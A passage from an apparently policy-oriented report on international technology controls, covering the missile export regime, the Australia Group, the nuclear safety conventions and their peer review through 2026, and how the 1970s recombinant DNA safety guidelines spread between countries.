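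China has not joined the regime. It sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres in a deal that came to light in 1988. In 1992 it promised the United States in writing to follow the guidelines, partly in return for the lifting of sanctions over M-11 missile technology for Pakistan. The promise was hard to rely on because Chinese leaders disputed how the limits applied to the M-11, and the state's arms exporters operated with little supervision. China also refused to accept the changes of January 1993, when the members extended the guidelines to missiles intended for chemical and biological weapons.

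### Which programmes slowed

The effect on a buyer seems to have depended largely on who its suppliers were. The table, based on Bowen and Ozga, describes five cases up to about 1993.

| Country | Important outside suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Western European firms | Cancelled the Condor II in 1990 |
| Brazil | Western firms | Delays to its space launcher; cancellation of two series of missiles |
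| India | Western firms; Russia, for launcher engines | Some delays, but tests of the long-range Agni missile went ahead |
| Pakistan | China | Obtained M-11 technology |
| Iran and Syria | North Korea | Obtained Scud missiles and production technology |

Brazil offers some direct evidence of the regime's effect. In March 1988 its air force announced that it could not build its launcher before 1992 because of the regime's restrictions, although it may have been blaming the regime for delays that had other causes. North Korea shows the limits of sanctions, because it had much less to lose than Israel. It earned a large share of its income from missile sales and already faced a broad embargo, so the United States had little left to threaten it with.

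Bowen concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles dramatically by making them more expensive and politically harder to develop. He also credits American diplomatic pressure for the end of the Condor II, and the effect of that pressure is difficult to separate from that of the embargo. A study for the Pentagon by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that a new space launcher was unlikely to earn back its development cost. American officials used this argument to help persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their projects, so these governments might have lost interest even without export controls. In 1996 an independent panel led by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, called the regime a positive influence but thought an American intelligence estimate had relied on it too heavily. A cautious conclusion is that the regime delayed programmes that needed its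 members' technology, often for years, but did much less where another supplier was willing to provide it.

### The buyers' objection

Seven wealthy countries wrote the guidelines in secret, and the countries that wanted the technology had no part in it. India objected that the rules were discriminatory and held back developing countries' economic progress. The members kept their own missiles, and some sold commercial satellite launches that a new Indian or Brazilian rocket might have competed with.

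Speier replies that giving buyers a say would have weakened the controls. In his view, the NPT began as a way for countries to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons, but became a bargain in which those countries demanded civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. A global missile treaty would bring similar demands for space launchers, which are interchangeable with missiles. Countries without launchers can buy launches on the open market instead. The guidelines also invite every state to apply the same export controls, but that invitation does not include access to the technology or the members' intelligence.

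His argument explains why suppliers preferred to negotiate alone, but it doesn't make the rules seem fair to anyone else. It also assumes that suppliers remain few. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, argued in the early 2000s that the regime could work only while its members alone held the key technology, and that this had long ceased to be true. Members' later decisions gave this criticism some support. India joined in 2016, after building the long-range missiles that the regime had tried to delay. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the presumption of denial to make some large drones easier to export. The New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the change, arguing that the old rule was badly out of date for many drones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Chinese drone sales were one reason for the decision and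 that critics feared it would weaken the regime. Because the regime is not legally binding, the United States could make this change without an amendment.

The members' discussions led to an agreement that included far more states than the supplier arrangement but committed them to much less. Smith (2002), in *Rules for the Road?*, reports that more than 80 states agreed on a draft code of conduct on ballistic missiles, which governments adopted at The Hague in November 2002. The code calls for restraint in developing, testing and exporting ballistic missiles but does not ban them.

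### The Australia Group

Suppliers of chemicals had faced the same difficulty a little earlier. After United Nations investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, several governments began to require licences for exports of the ingredients. Their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that they align their controls, and what became the Australia Group first met in Brussels in June 1985. Its members still make their own licensing decisions but use common lists, which now include biological materials and equipment. The University of Georgia Center for International Trade and Security (2002) counts the group among four informal export control regimes, alongside the missile regime and similar groups for nuclear technology and conventional arms.

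The missile regime extended one country's controls to its allies, whereas the Australia Group reconciled controls that several countries had already adopted. Chemical weapons also came under a global treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. It bans the weapons for suppliers and buyers alike and provides for inspections. Buyers had helped write the convention, but the suppliers in the Australia Group kept their separate controls and continued to decide among themselves what to sell. Some developing countries, especially Iran, objected that these controls were inconsistent with the convention, according to Speier.

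## Accidents, peer review and the nuclear safety conventions

A country lost few customers abroad by adopting stricter reactor rules, so governments needed one another's cooperation less than missile suppliers did. For about thirty years they regulated reactors at home, and their international work on safety was mostly advisory.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 showed people in other countries that a foreign reactor could harm them, and it led to two treaties in five months. A treaty on the safety of power plants took another eight years. It is an incentive convention, which sets general duties, leaves the detailed rules to each state, and relies on reports and peer review instead of inspection or penalties.

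| Instrument | Adopted | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Tell states that an accident may affect them |
| Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | Answer requests for help promptly |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 June 1994 | 24 October 1996 | Regulate civil power reactors and report to other parties |
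| Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste | 5 September 1997 | 18 June 2001 | Regulate spent fuel and waste and report to other parties |
| Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety | 9 February 2015 | Not binding | Design new plants to avoid large releases and improve old ones where reasonably practicable |

### National licensing before 1986

Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start because it came out of weapons programmes. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material and the plants that made it under a new Atomic Energy Commission, so private companies could not run reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to licensed companies. It let the commission set standards to protect health and minimise danger to life and property, but the commission also had to promote the industry.

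A company needed a permit from the US Atomic Energy Commission to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. The commission would let a company begin construction before it had answered every safety question, as long as it answered the rest before starting the reactor. Trade unions challenged this practice over a reactor near Detroit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. The reactor's fuel partly melted five years later. Critics argued that one agency should not both promote and regulate an industry, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

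Britain introduced reactor licensing after an accident. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive iodine. The government stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Parliament passed a licensing act in 1959, and a new inspectorate began to oversee commercial reactors. The act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale.

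In the Soviet Union the same ministries designed, built and ran the reactors. Several bodies shared supervision of them until 1983, when the government created a single state committee for nuclear power safety. The country had technical safety rules but no general law on nuclear energy, and the committee had little power to stop a project that a ministry wanted. A Soviet commission concluded in 1991 that the Chernobyl reactor's design broke several of the country's own rules.

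The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could write safety standards but could not impose them on a country's own reactors. It published rules for transporting radioactive material in 1961 and basic standards for radiation protection in 1962. In 1974 it began a series on power plants, which included five codes and 55 more detailed guides by the time of the Chernobyl accident. A state could make any of these documents binding by copying it into its own law.

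### Why safety stayed out of treaties

Proposals for a convention on reactor safety go back to the 1960s. In the collection *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), three IAEA lawyers explain why these proposals failed. Binding international rules had long covered ships and aircraft, which travel between countries, but a power plant stays inside one state's jurisdiction, so states treated its safety as their own business.

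The history of the IAEA's standards fits this explanation. Its transport rules, which cover material that does cross borders, won almost universal acceptance in national laws and international agreements. So did its radiation standards, which drew on the advice of a private scientific commission. Reactors also differed greatly in design, and some of the expertise behind them was a military secret. A government that found an IAEA code useful could adopt it without giving foreigners the right to ask whether its plants complied.

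States were slow even to promise each other help. Four Nordic countries signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, but by 1967 the agency had given up on a wider one. Interest revived after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives draft a convention on safety cooperation and emergency assistance. The IAEA chose to write guidelines first because a treaty would take time, and it thought negotiators might use them later.

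The International Atomic Energy Agency issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had released little radioactivity and done no noticeable harm outside the United States. Without another accident, the guidelines might have remained voluntary for a long time.

### Two conventions in five months

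On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactivity that had come from elsewhere. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening but gave few details. Without them, other governments could not act in time to protect people. They also had little legal basis for complaint. Under international custom, neighbouring states were expected to cooperate, but there was no deadline and no specification of what they had to disclose. The Soviet Union had joined a 1979 convention on air pollution across borders, but lawyers doubted that it covered radioactivity.

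Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called in May for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, so the country responsible for the accident was willing to negotiate. On 21 May the IAEA's board set up groups of experts to draft the two conventions. The experts began work on 21 July and finished in about a month. Governments adopted both conventions at a special session in September.

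The experts worked so fast because the IAEA's staff gave them working drafts of both treaties, along with the guidelines written after Three Mile Island. Governments also left aside the harder question of how safe the power plants themselves had to be.

If a state's nuclear accident has affected or may affect other states, the Early Notification Convention requires it to inform them, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The duty covers military reactors as well as civil ones. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional, which India complained about when it signed.

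The Assistance Convention is weaker. A state may ask for help, and the state it asks must promptly decide whether it can provide any. The IAEA's draft would have required that state to use its "best endeavours" to help, but the negotiators removed this requirement. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had called even the draft "a bona fide obligation – but it does not go very far". The convention's more practical provisions settle questions that could otherwise delay a rescue team, such as who directs it, who pays, and who is liable for any damage it causes.

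The German lawyer Norbert Pelzer points to a serious loophole in the Early Notification Convention. The duty to notify applies only if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could be significant for safety in another state. The state where the accident happened decides whether those conditions are met. Soviet officials claimed in 1986 that the release had not harmed other countries, so Pelzer thinks that if the convention had been in force, the Soviet Union would probably have stayed silent and been within its rights. The text does not require that conclusion. Berthold Moser, another contributor to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, reads it as creating the duty when a release is probable and might cross a border. On Moser's reading, the Soviet Union would have broken the treaty by staying silent, but nobody could have proved it in the first days, when the information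 was most useful.

The same difficulty arose in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russian authorities denied having an accident there, and no state reported one. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so even an admitted accident might not have triggered the duty to report. Rules on reporting AI incidents also have to specify who decides whether an event is serious enough to report.

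Pelzer defends the conventions despite these faults. They replaced vague custom with written duties, and many states added more specific agreements with their neighbours. By November 2005, 97 states had joined the first convention and 94 the second. Pelzer also thinks a stronger duty was not achievable during the Cold War.

Chernobyl sped up work on another unfinished agreement, on compensation. The Paris and Vienna conventions of the early 1960s made the operator of a plant liable for nuclear damage. A victim in a country that belonged to one could not rely on the other, and the Soviet Union belonged to neither. In 1974 experts drafted a protocol linking the two, then shelved it. The IAEA took up the idea again in 1984, two years before the accident. A joint working group agreed on a text in four days in October 1987, and governments adopted it in September 1988.

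The accident also affected national law. Pelzer mentions stricter licensing, moratoriums on new plants, and decisions to phase out nuclear power in Sweden, Germany and Belgium. But Germany passed its phase-out law in 2002 and Belgium in 2003, after green parties had entered both governments, so Chernobyl is at most a distant cause of those two laws.

### Drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1990–1994

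Between Chernobyl and the first moves towards a convention on reactor safety, the Soviet bloc began to break up and western governments learned more about its reactors. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed that the IAEA hold a conference on safety. At the conference, in September 1991, the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, called for a convention. Germany had just closed the Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald that it had inherited from East Germany.

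*International convention on nuclear safety*, by the IAEA lawyer Odette Jankowitsch and her colleague Flakus, describes the negotiations that followed. The agency's general conference asked for an outline later that month, and a small group of experts met in December. From May 1992 a larger group, open to every IAEA member, met seven times under Zygmund Domaratzki of the Canadian regulator. At its second meeting, in October 1992, the group agreed to aim for a convention with an "incentive character". The negotiators never defined the phrase, but Jankowitsch later explained it as a form of encouragement.

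Countries with few or no nuclear power plants, mostly in Europe, wanted a treaty that covered research reactors and waste as well as power plants, with detailed standards in annexes or protocols. Some of them wanted compulsory IAEA inspections. The IAEA's staff had also suggested a framework convention with protocols, like the one on ozone. Regulators and officials from countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a single text of broad principles limited to power plants, and those countries got most of what they wanted. In return they accepted a commitment, now in the preamble, to negotiate a separate convention on waste, which became the Joint Convention of 1997.

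China and most developing countries also wanted a right to technical help, because they were being asked to meet standards that richer countries had set. The main OECD countries feared that such a right would oblige them to help states that had not promised to give up nuclear weapons. The final text lists technical cooperation among the convention's aims, "where appropriate", but does not require anyone to provide it.

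Representatives of 84 countries adopted the convention on 17 June 1994 without a vote. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from states with a working reactor, about half of the states that had nuclear power plants. Countries without reactors therefore could not bring it into force by themselves.

### What the convention requires

Each party to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety must have a law that sets safety requirements, prohibits anyone from running a plant without a licence, and provides for inspection and enforcement (Article 7). It must give its regulator enough authority, money and staff, and keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (Article 8). Congress had split up the US Atomic Energy Commission twenty years earlier to achieve much the same separation. The licence holder has the main responsibility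 for safety. Other articles cover training, emergency plans, siting, design and operation, but they contain few numerical requirements. For example, radiation doses must stay below each country's own limits.

Much of this came from national practice through the IAEA. The first group of experts based its work on the agency's draft *Safety Fundamentals*, a statement of principles on which national regulators broadly agreed. *Safety Fundamentals* described safety from a national regulator's point of view, so a team of lawyers and engineers had to turn it into duties that one state could owe another. Blix told the delegates in 1994 that the convention would "give many well-known principles the force of law".

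About every three years, each party must report to the others on how it has carried out its duties. Regulators read one another's reports, send written questions and discuss the answers in groups, under rules that protect confidentiality. If parties disagree about what the convention means, they consult at a review meeting, since the convention gives no court a role. The IAEA provides the secretariat but has no power under the convention to inspect plants.

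The drafters chose this method because they believed states' self-interest would do more for safety than any outside control possible under international law. An accident in one country could turn voters in others against nuclear power, so every country with reactors had a reason to prevent accidents at home and to worry about safety abroad.

Their argument works better for some safety improvements than for others. If improving an old reactor would save the country more than it costs, foreign regulators may only need to point out the danger. If much of the benefit would go to neighbouring countries, the government may spend more on the work than its own country gains. Advice alone is then unlikely to persuade it, just as advice is unlikely to persuade a supplier that profits from a missile sale.

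Improving or closing many of the older reactors in eastern Europe probably cost their governments more than they stood to gain. Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which was aimed at these reactors, requires a state to review its existing plants, make all "reasonably practicable improvements" and, if it cannot make a plant safe enough, plan to close it as soon as practically possible. But the state can consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when it chooses a date. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union made this a condition of membership and paid part of the cost. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after the G7 and the EU offered financial support. Peer review may have helped identify the worst plants, but money and the prospect of EU membership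 persuaded governments to close them.

### Japan's regulator and the Swiss amendment

Downs and colleagues warned that states may comply with a treaty only because it asks little of them. At their third review meeting, in April 2005, the parties concluded that every state there was complying with the convention. Japan was a party, and its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. India had joined a few weeks earlier, and its regulator answered to a commission whose chairman also ran the country's nuclear programme. Either the parties read Article 8 very generously or they did not want to accuse one another.

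On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. Japan created a more independent regulator only after the accident, in September 2012, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety had required an effectively separate one since 1996.

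In 2013 Switzerland proposed making the convention stricter by amending Article 18, which covers design and construction. The amendment would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that would contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. The same objectives would have guided improvements to existing plants. This was the expensive part, because an owner can design a new reactor to meet such a requirement but may have to rebuild much of an old one or close it.

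The parties try to adopt amendments by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which can also adopt it by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus. In April 2014, the parties sent the Swiss amendment to a conference. The United States, which had about a hundred reactors, most of them decades old, opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave different states with different duties. The objection was fair, since an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, but it applies to almost any attempt to strengthen a treaty.

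The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Under the declaration, new plants should meet an objective close to the Swiss one. Existing plants should have regular safety assessments and timely "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Article 6 already required all reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when a state joined, so the declaration added more for new reactors than for old ones.

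The European Union had gone further in July 2014 by putting a similar objective into a directive that binds its members. As with the declaration, the objective applies in full to new plants and guides reasonably practicable improvements at old ones. European governments thus bound one another to a rule that they could not persuade the convention's other parties to accept.

### Evidence on peer review

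The tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. Parties had to submit their reports by September 2025, their questions by mid-December and their answers by mid-March. They then spent a week in seven groups that mixed countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each group had to reach consensus on a review of every country in it.

According to the *Summary Report* (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 2026), the convention has 98 parties, of which 37 have nuclear plants that are running, under construction or permanently shut. Eighty-seven parties attended the review meeting. Thirteen did not submit a report, and another eleven submitted theirs late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Thirty-three did not ask any written questions. The other 65 asked 5,481, or about 84 each, and only 79 of those questions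 went unanswered.

The parties concluded that weak participation makes peer review less effective. Weak participation matters less for reactor safety than the totals suggest, because none of the thirteen states that did not submit a report has a nuclear power plant. But these states lose the chance to question countries whose reactors could affect them, which was one of the main reasons for states without reactors to join. The volume of questions and answers among countries with plants suggests that most of their regulators take peer review seriously.

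It is harder to show that the questions change anything. In 2026 the groups listed 164 challenges and 57 suggestions but praised 207 areas of good performance, and the parties admitted that the groups had applied different standards. Some countries report that they acted on earlier advice. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*, Vietnam has dealt with most of the recommendations from the previous meeting, especially on institutions and staff. It also passed a new atomic energy law in 2025. But Vietnam had decided in November 2024 to restart its plans for a nuclear power station, which would have required new law and more staff anyway.

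The United Arab Emirates makes a similar claim in *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear safety at International Review Meeting* (2026), an article by its state news agency, WAM. The article lists new rules on cybersecurity and operator certification, and describes the country's work as consistent with the Vienna Declaration. It does not link any particular rule to a comment from another country.

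Under the convention, states report on their own nuclear safety. The NRC and an institute run by the American nuclear industry prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), so the regulator and the operators were describing their own work. Such reports can still be useful, because a specialist abroad may notice an omission and ask about it. The convention does not let reviewers visit the plant to check the answer. A state can invite a separate team of IAEA experts to visit, and reports to the review meetings now cover how states have responded to these visits.

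Better evidence comes from the first meeting under the Joint Convention on waste, where the parties found that several states had improved their management of fuel or waste while preparing for the meeting. A deadline and an audience of fellow specialists may have led officials to do work sooner that they already wanted to do. IAEA lawyers, whose agency runs the peer review process, report this and add that about three times as many delegates attended the second nuclear safety meeting, in 2002, as the first, in 1999. They conclude that early pessimism about peer review was mistaken.

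A proper test of the convention would compare similar plants in states that have and have not joined, but almost every state with nuclear plants has joined. Iran, whose Bushehr plant began supplying electricity in 2011, is missing from the 2026 list of parties and appears to be the only state with an operating plant that has not joined. Peer review probably helps willing regulators learn from each other and argue for more staff or money at home. There is much less evidence that it has made an unwilling government do anything expensive.

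War has exposed another limit. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argues that the occupation stops Ukraine's regulator from exercising effective control and from fully meeting its duties under the convention. The meeting's report records that one party had lost control of a plant because of armed conflict, but names neither the party nor the state responsible. Russia is also a party to the convention, and the report needed consensus. The Swiss regulator ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026) describes long and difficult negotiations over the wording and credits Swiss mediation for the agreement.

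### Whether national law or the accident produced the conventions

The timing suggests that the Chernobyl accident led to the 1986 conventions. The United States had licensed civil reactors since the 1950s and Britain since about 1960, but neither system had led to a safety treaty. The IAEA's board ordered drafts within a month of the accident, and its decision mentioned Chernobyl. National licensing laws also contributed little to the text of the conventions, because a state can warn its neighbours without sharing their reactor rules.

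Earlier accidents had not led to a treaty. Windscale led to a British licensing act, and Three Mile Island led to guidelines in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl's fallout reached many countries, where people had to ask whether their milk and vegetables were safe and governments had to answer without Soviet data. The 1986 conventions took months instead of years because the guidelines already existed, but no treaty had followed from them before Chernobyl.

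The Convention on Nuclear Safety had more mixed origins. Jankowitsch traces its political origins to a wish to prevent accidents rather than respond to one, and five years passed between Chernobyl and the call for a convention. But western governments had learned from Chernobyl why Soviet-designed reactors concerned them, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc gave them a chance to act. Most of the convention's content came from national law. Without established regulators in North America, western Europe and Japan, there would have been no agreed principles to put into the *Safety Fundamentals*, and the talks would probably have taken much longer than two years.

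These regulators also had a large say in how strict the convention would be. They preferred broad principles that their own systems already met, or could claim to meet, so for most countries with established regulators the convention largely codified existing practice. It required more of the new post-Soviet states, which had to replace Soviet rules with their own laws and regulators. But they had advice from western governments, the EU and the IAEA, and would have needed such laws without a treaty, so the convention's separate effect there is also uncertain.

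Fukushima is a useful comparison because the regulators, principles and review meetings were already in place when it happened. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl, but most of the fallout on land fell in Japan, and the governments asking for a stricter treaty were not the ones that would have faced the largest bills for old reactors.

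## Spread by imitation and the recombinant DNA guidelines

Nuclear regulators' common principles eventually became treaty law, but safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species, spread to more than twenty countries in the late 1970s without a treaty. Most of these countries took at least part of their rules from guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had written for its own grant holders.

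Policy diffusion is the spread of similar rules from state to state by imitation, professional contact or funding conditions, without an agreement. Copying a foreign text saves a government the work of writing its own, which helps most in a country with few specialists. Scientists who sit on both national and international committees can bring the same advice home from international meetings. A research funder can require its grant holders to follow its rules even when they work abroad. Competition also spreads rules, usually laxer ones, because researchers under stricter limits than their rivals will ask for the looser limits. (Access to a large market can lead to similar rules too, as with tankers.) Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes a similar "cross-pollination" of recent AI rules through conferences, standards bodies and industry lobbying.

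Similar rules alone don't prove copying, but the recombinant DNA case also offers borrowed wording and committees' records of which foreign text they chose.

### The moratorium and Asilomar, 1974–1975

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, adds a piece of DNA from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the new piece each time it divides. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an official account from 1983, says the addition is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own DNA. But nobody knew what even a small addition might do. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already made hybrid molecules containing DNA from a monkey tumour virus.

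In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

Scientists complied voluntarily, though some Europeans were suspicious. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were keeping the technique to themselves by publishing the first interesting results and then telling everyone else to stop.

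The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). European governments contributed about $6,000 to send members of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the likely hazard. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar meeting ended.

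### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and any deliberate release of modified organisms. For other experiments, they set a level of physical containment, meaning equipment and practices that keep organisms inside the laboratory.

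| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary microbiology laboratory, like those in hospitals |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of organisms that are unlikely to survive an escape. At the lowest level, EK1, scientists used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 they needed a weakened strain, such as one that depends on nutrients rare in nature or dies in sunlight, and had to send data on its survival to the NIH. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals. Scientists could sometimes trade one kind of containment for the other. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, they could use either a P3 laboratory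 with an EK3 strain or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain.

Each university needed an institutional biosafety committee to oversee recombinant DNA research. Most already had one for other hazards. From December 1978, at least two members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community.

The NIH could attach conditions to its grants, but it had no power over companies that paid for their own research. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for their grant holders. University scientists therefore faced rules that their commercial rivals could ignore. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. More than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter in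 a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the lack of legislation partly to the guidelines.

Some American towns and states acted instead. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard 75 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the council let the work proceed under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Five other towns and cities made the guidelines compulsory, and New York State and Maryland passed laws. In January 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most had decided to comply.

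### A choice of two texts

The NIH hoped from the start to influence foreign laboratories, and in its 1976 statement it gave this as one reason for issuing the guidelines before finishing its environmental review. EMBO had already set up a committee to advise European governments. In February 1976, four months before the guidelines came out, the committee proposed using them throughout western Europe except in Britain. Its members saw no point in drafting European rules when the risks were still conjecture. Two of them, Sydney Brenner and John Tooze, had attended the American drafting meetings.

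Europeans also influenced the American rules. EMBO's committee thought the rules did not need to be any stricter than the American draft, and Weissmann wrote to the NIH that the evidence did not justify tightening it. At the time, the journalist Nicholas Wade called this influence a kind of "veto power". The NIH wanted other countries to adopt its rules, so it had a reason to listen to them before it finalized the draft.

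Britain produced the main alternative to the NIH guidelines. In the summer of 1976 a working party under Robert Williams, the head of the country's public health laboratories, recommended stricter physical containment than the NIH but gave less detail on biological containment. A new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists, would assess experiments case by case. From 1978, regulations under Britain's general workplace safety law required everyone doing this research to notify the authorities. The requirement covered companies, which Congress had failed to bring under the American rules.

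In October 1976 the European Science Foundation, an association of research councils and academies, recommended the British code. According to Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, the foundation chose it because it covered every laboratory, relied more on proven physical methods and could adapt to each experiment. EMBO's committee compared the British and American systems and left each country to choose. Both bodies advised against mixing the two, and the foundation worried that countries would pick the laxer parts of each. Australia did mix them but largely avoided this problem, taking its physical containment from Britain's stricter rules and its biological containment from the more detailed American ones.

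### Who copied what

Russell's thesis covers 32 states, including the United States and Britain. Going by his descriptions, 21 of the other 30 had taken some or all of their rules from the NIH by about 1980.

| Source of the rules | Adopters |
|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Brazil, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Both American and British rules | Australia, Belgium, Canada, East Germany, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Taiwan, West Germany |
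| American and Soviet rules | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia |
| British code | Denmark |

The second row includes countries that wrote their own guidelines but drew on both models. Of the eight states missing from the table, Italy used its own guidelines, while India and Iran had no known guidelines and little or no research. Some of the others had borrowed rules, but Russell does not identify the source.

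Copying made sense for a country like Poland, which had three laboratories doing recombinant DNA work in 1980. Governments also copied across Cold War lines. Hungary made the American guidelines legally enforceable, which the United States had not done for its own companies. But governments could apply the same text very differently. The Netherlands used American guidelines, yet political opposition kept Dutch controls among the toughest in the world until at least 1981.

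The professional network was small and close. Tooze was secretary of both EMBO's committee and a similar one at the International Council of Scientific Unions, and he belonged to the European Science Foundation's liaison committee on recombinant DNA. Many of his colleagues at EMBO also advised their own governments. The NIH and the Canadian Medical Research Council sent representatives to the liaison committee, so national officials heard about proposed changes in North America directly from the people making them.

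Most national committees enforced their guidelines through control of research grants, so compliance was usually voluntary for companies. The NIH also applied its rules to foreign work involving American institutions. In 1980 a scientist from the University of California, Los Angeles, violated the guidelines by treating patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA, and he later lost some of his federal grants. Its control of grants gave the NIH influence over American researchers abroad, but not over Israeli or Italian scientists with other funding.

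### Relaxation from 1978

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In November EMBO's committee called for much lower containment. France then drafted guidelines along the lines EMBO wanted, and its control commission approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, a common human virus, in a P3 laboratory, while the NIH still required P4 for such work. At an NIH hearing that December, Tooze presented the European case for relaxing the rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules prevented.

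The NIH and EMBO organised a workshop at Ascot, England, the following month. Virologists there concluded that cloning viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations when it revised its guidelines in December 1978. It lowered containment requirements for most experiments, exempted some altogether and created a procedure for further changes, which it used about every three months. Other countries generally followed. Sweden, for example, had planned to use the British code, but by 1980 it was using the American guidelines, which were now less strict.

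Susan Wright argues that competition drove this relaxation, both in *Molecular Politics*, a history of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, and in the article *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. In her view, leading researchers and companies had from the beginning treated the hazards as a technical matter for biologists, and governments dismantled controls because they feared losing a valuable industry to foreign rivals. EMBO's records support part of this. In February 1980, its committee objected to stricter European rules because they would put molecular biologists "at a disadvantage".

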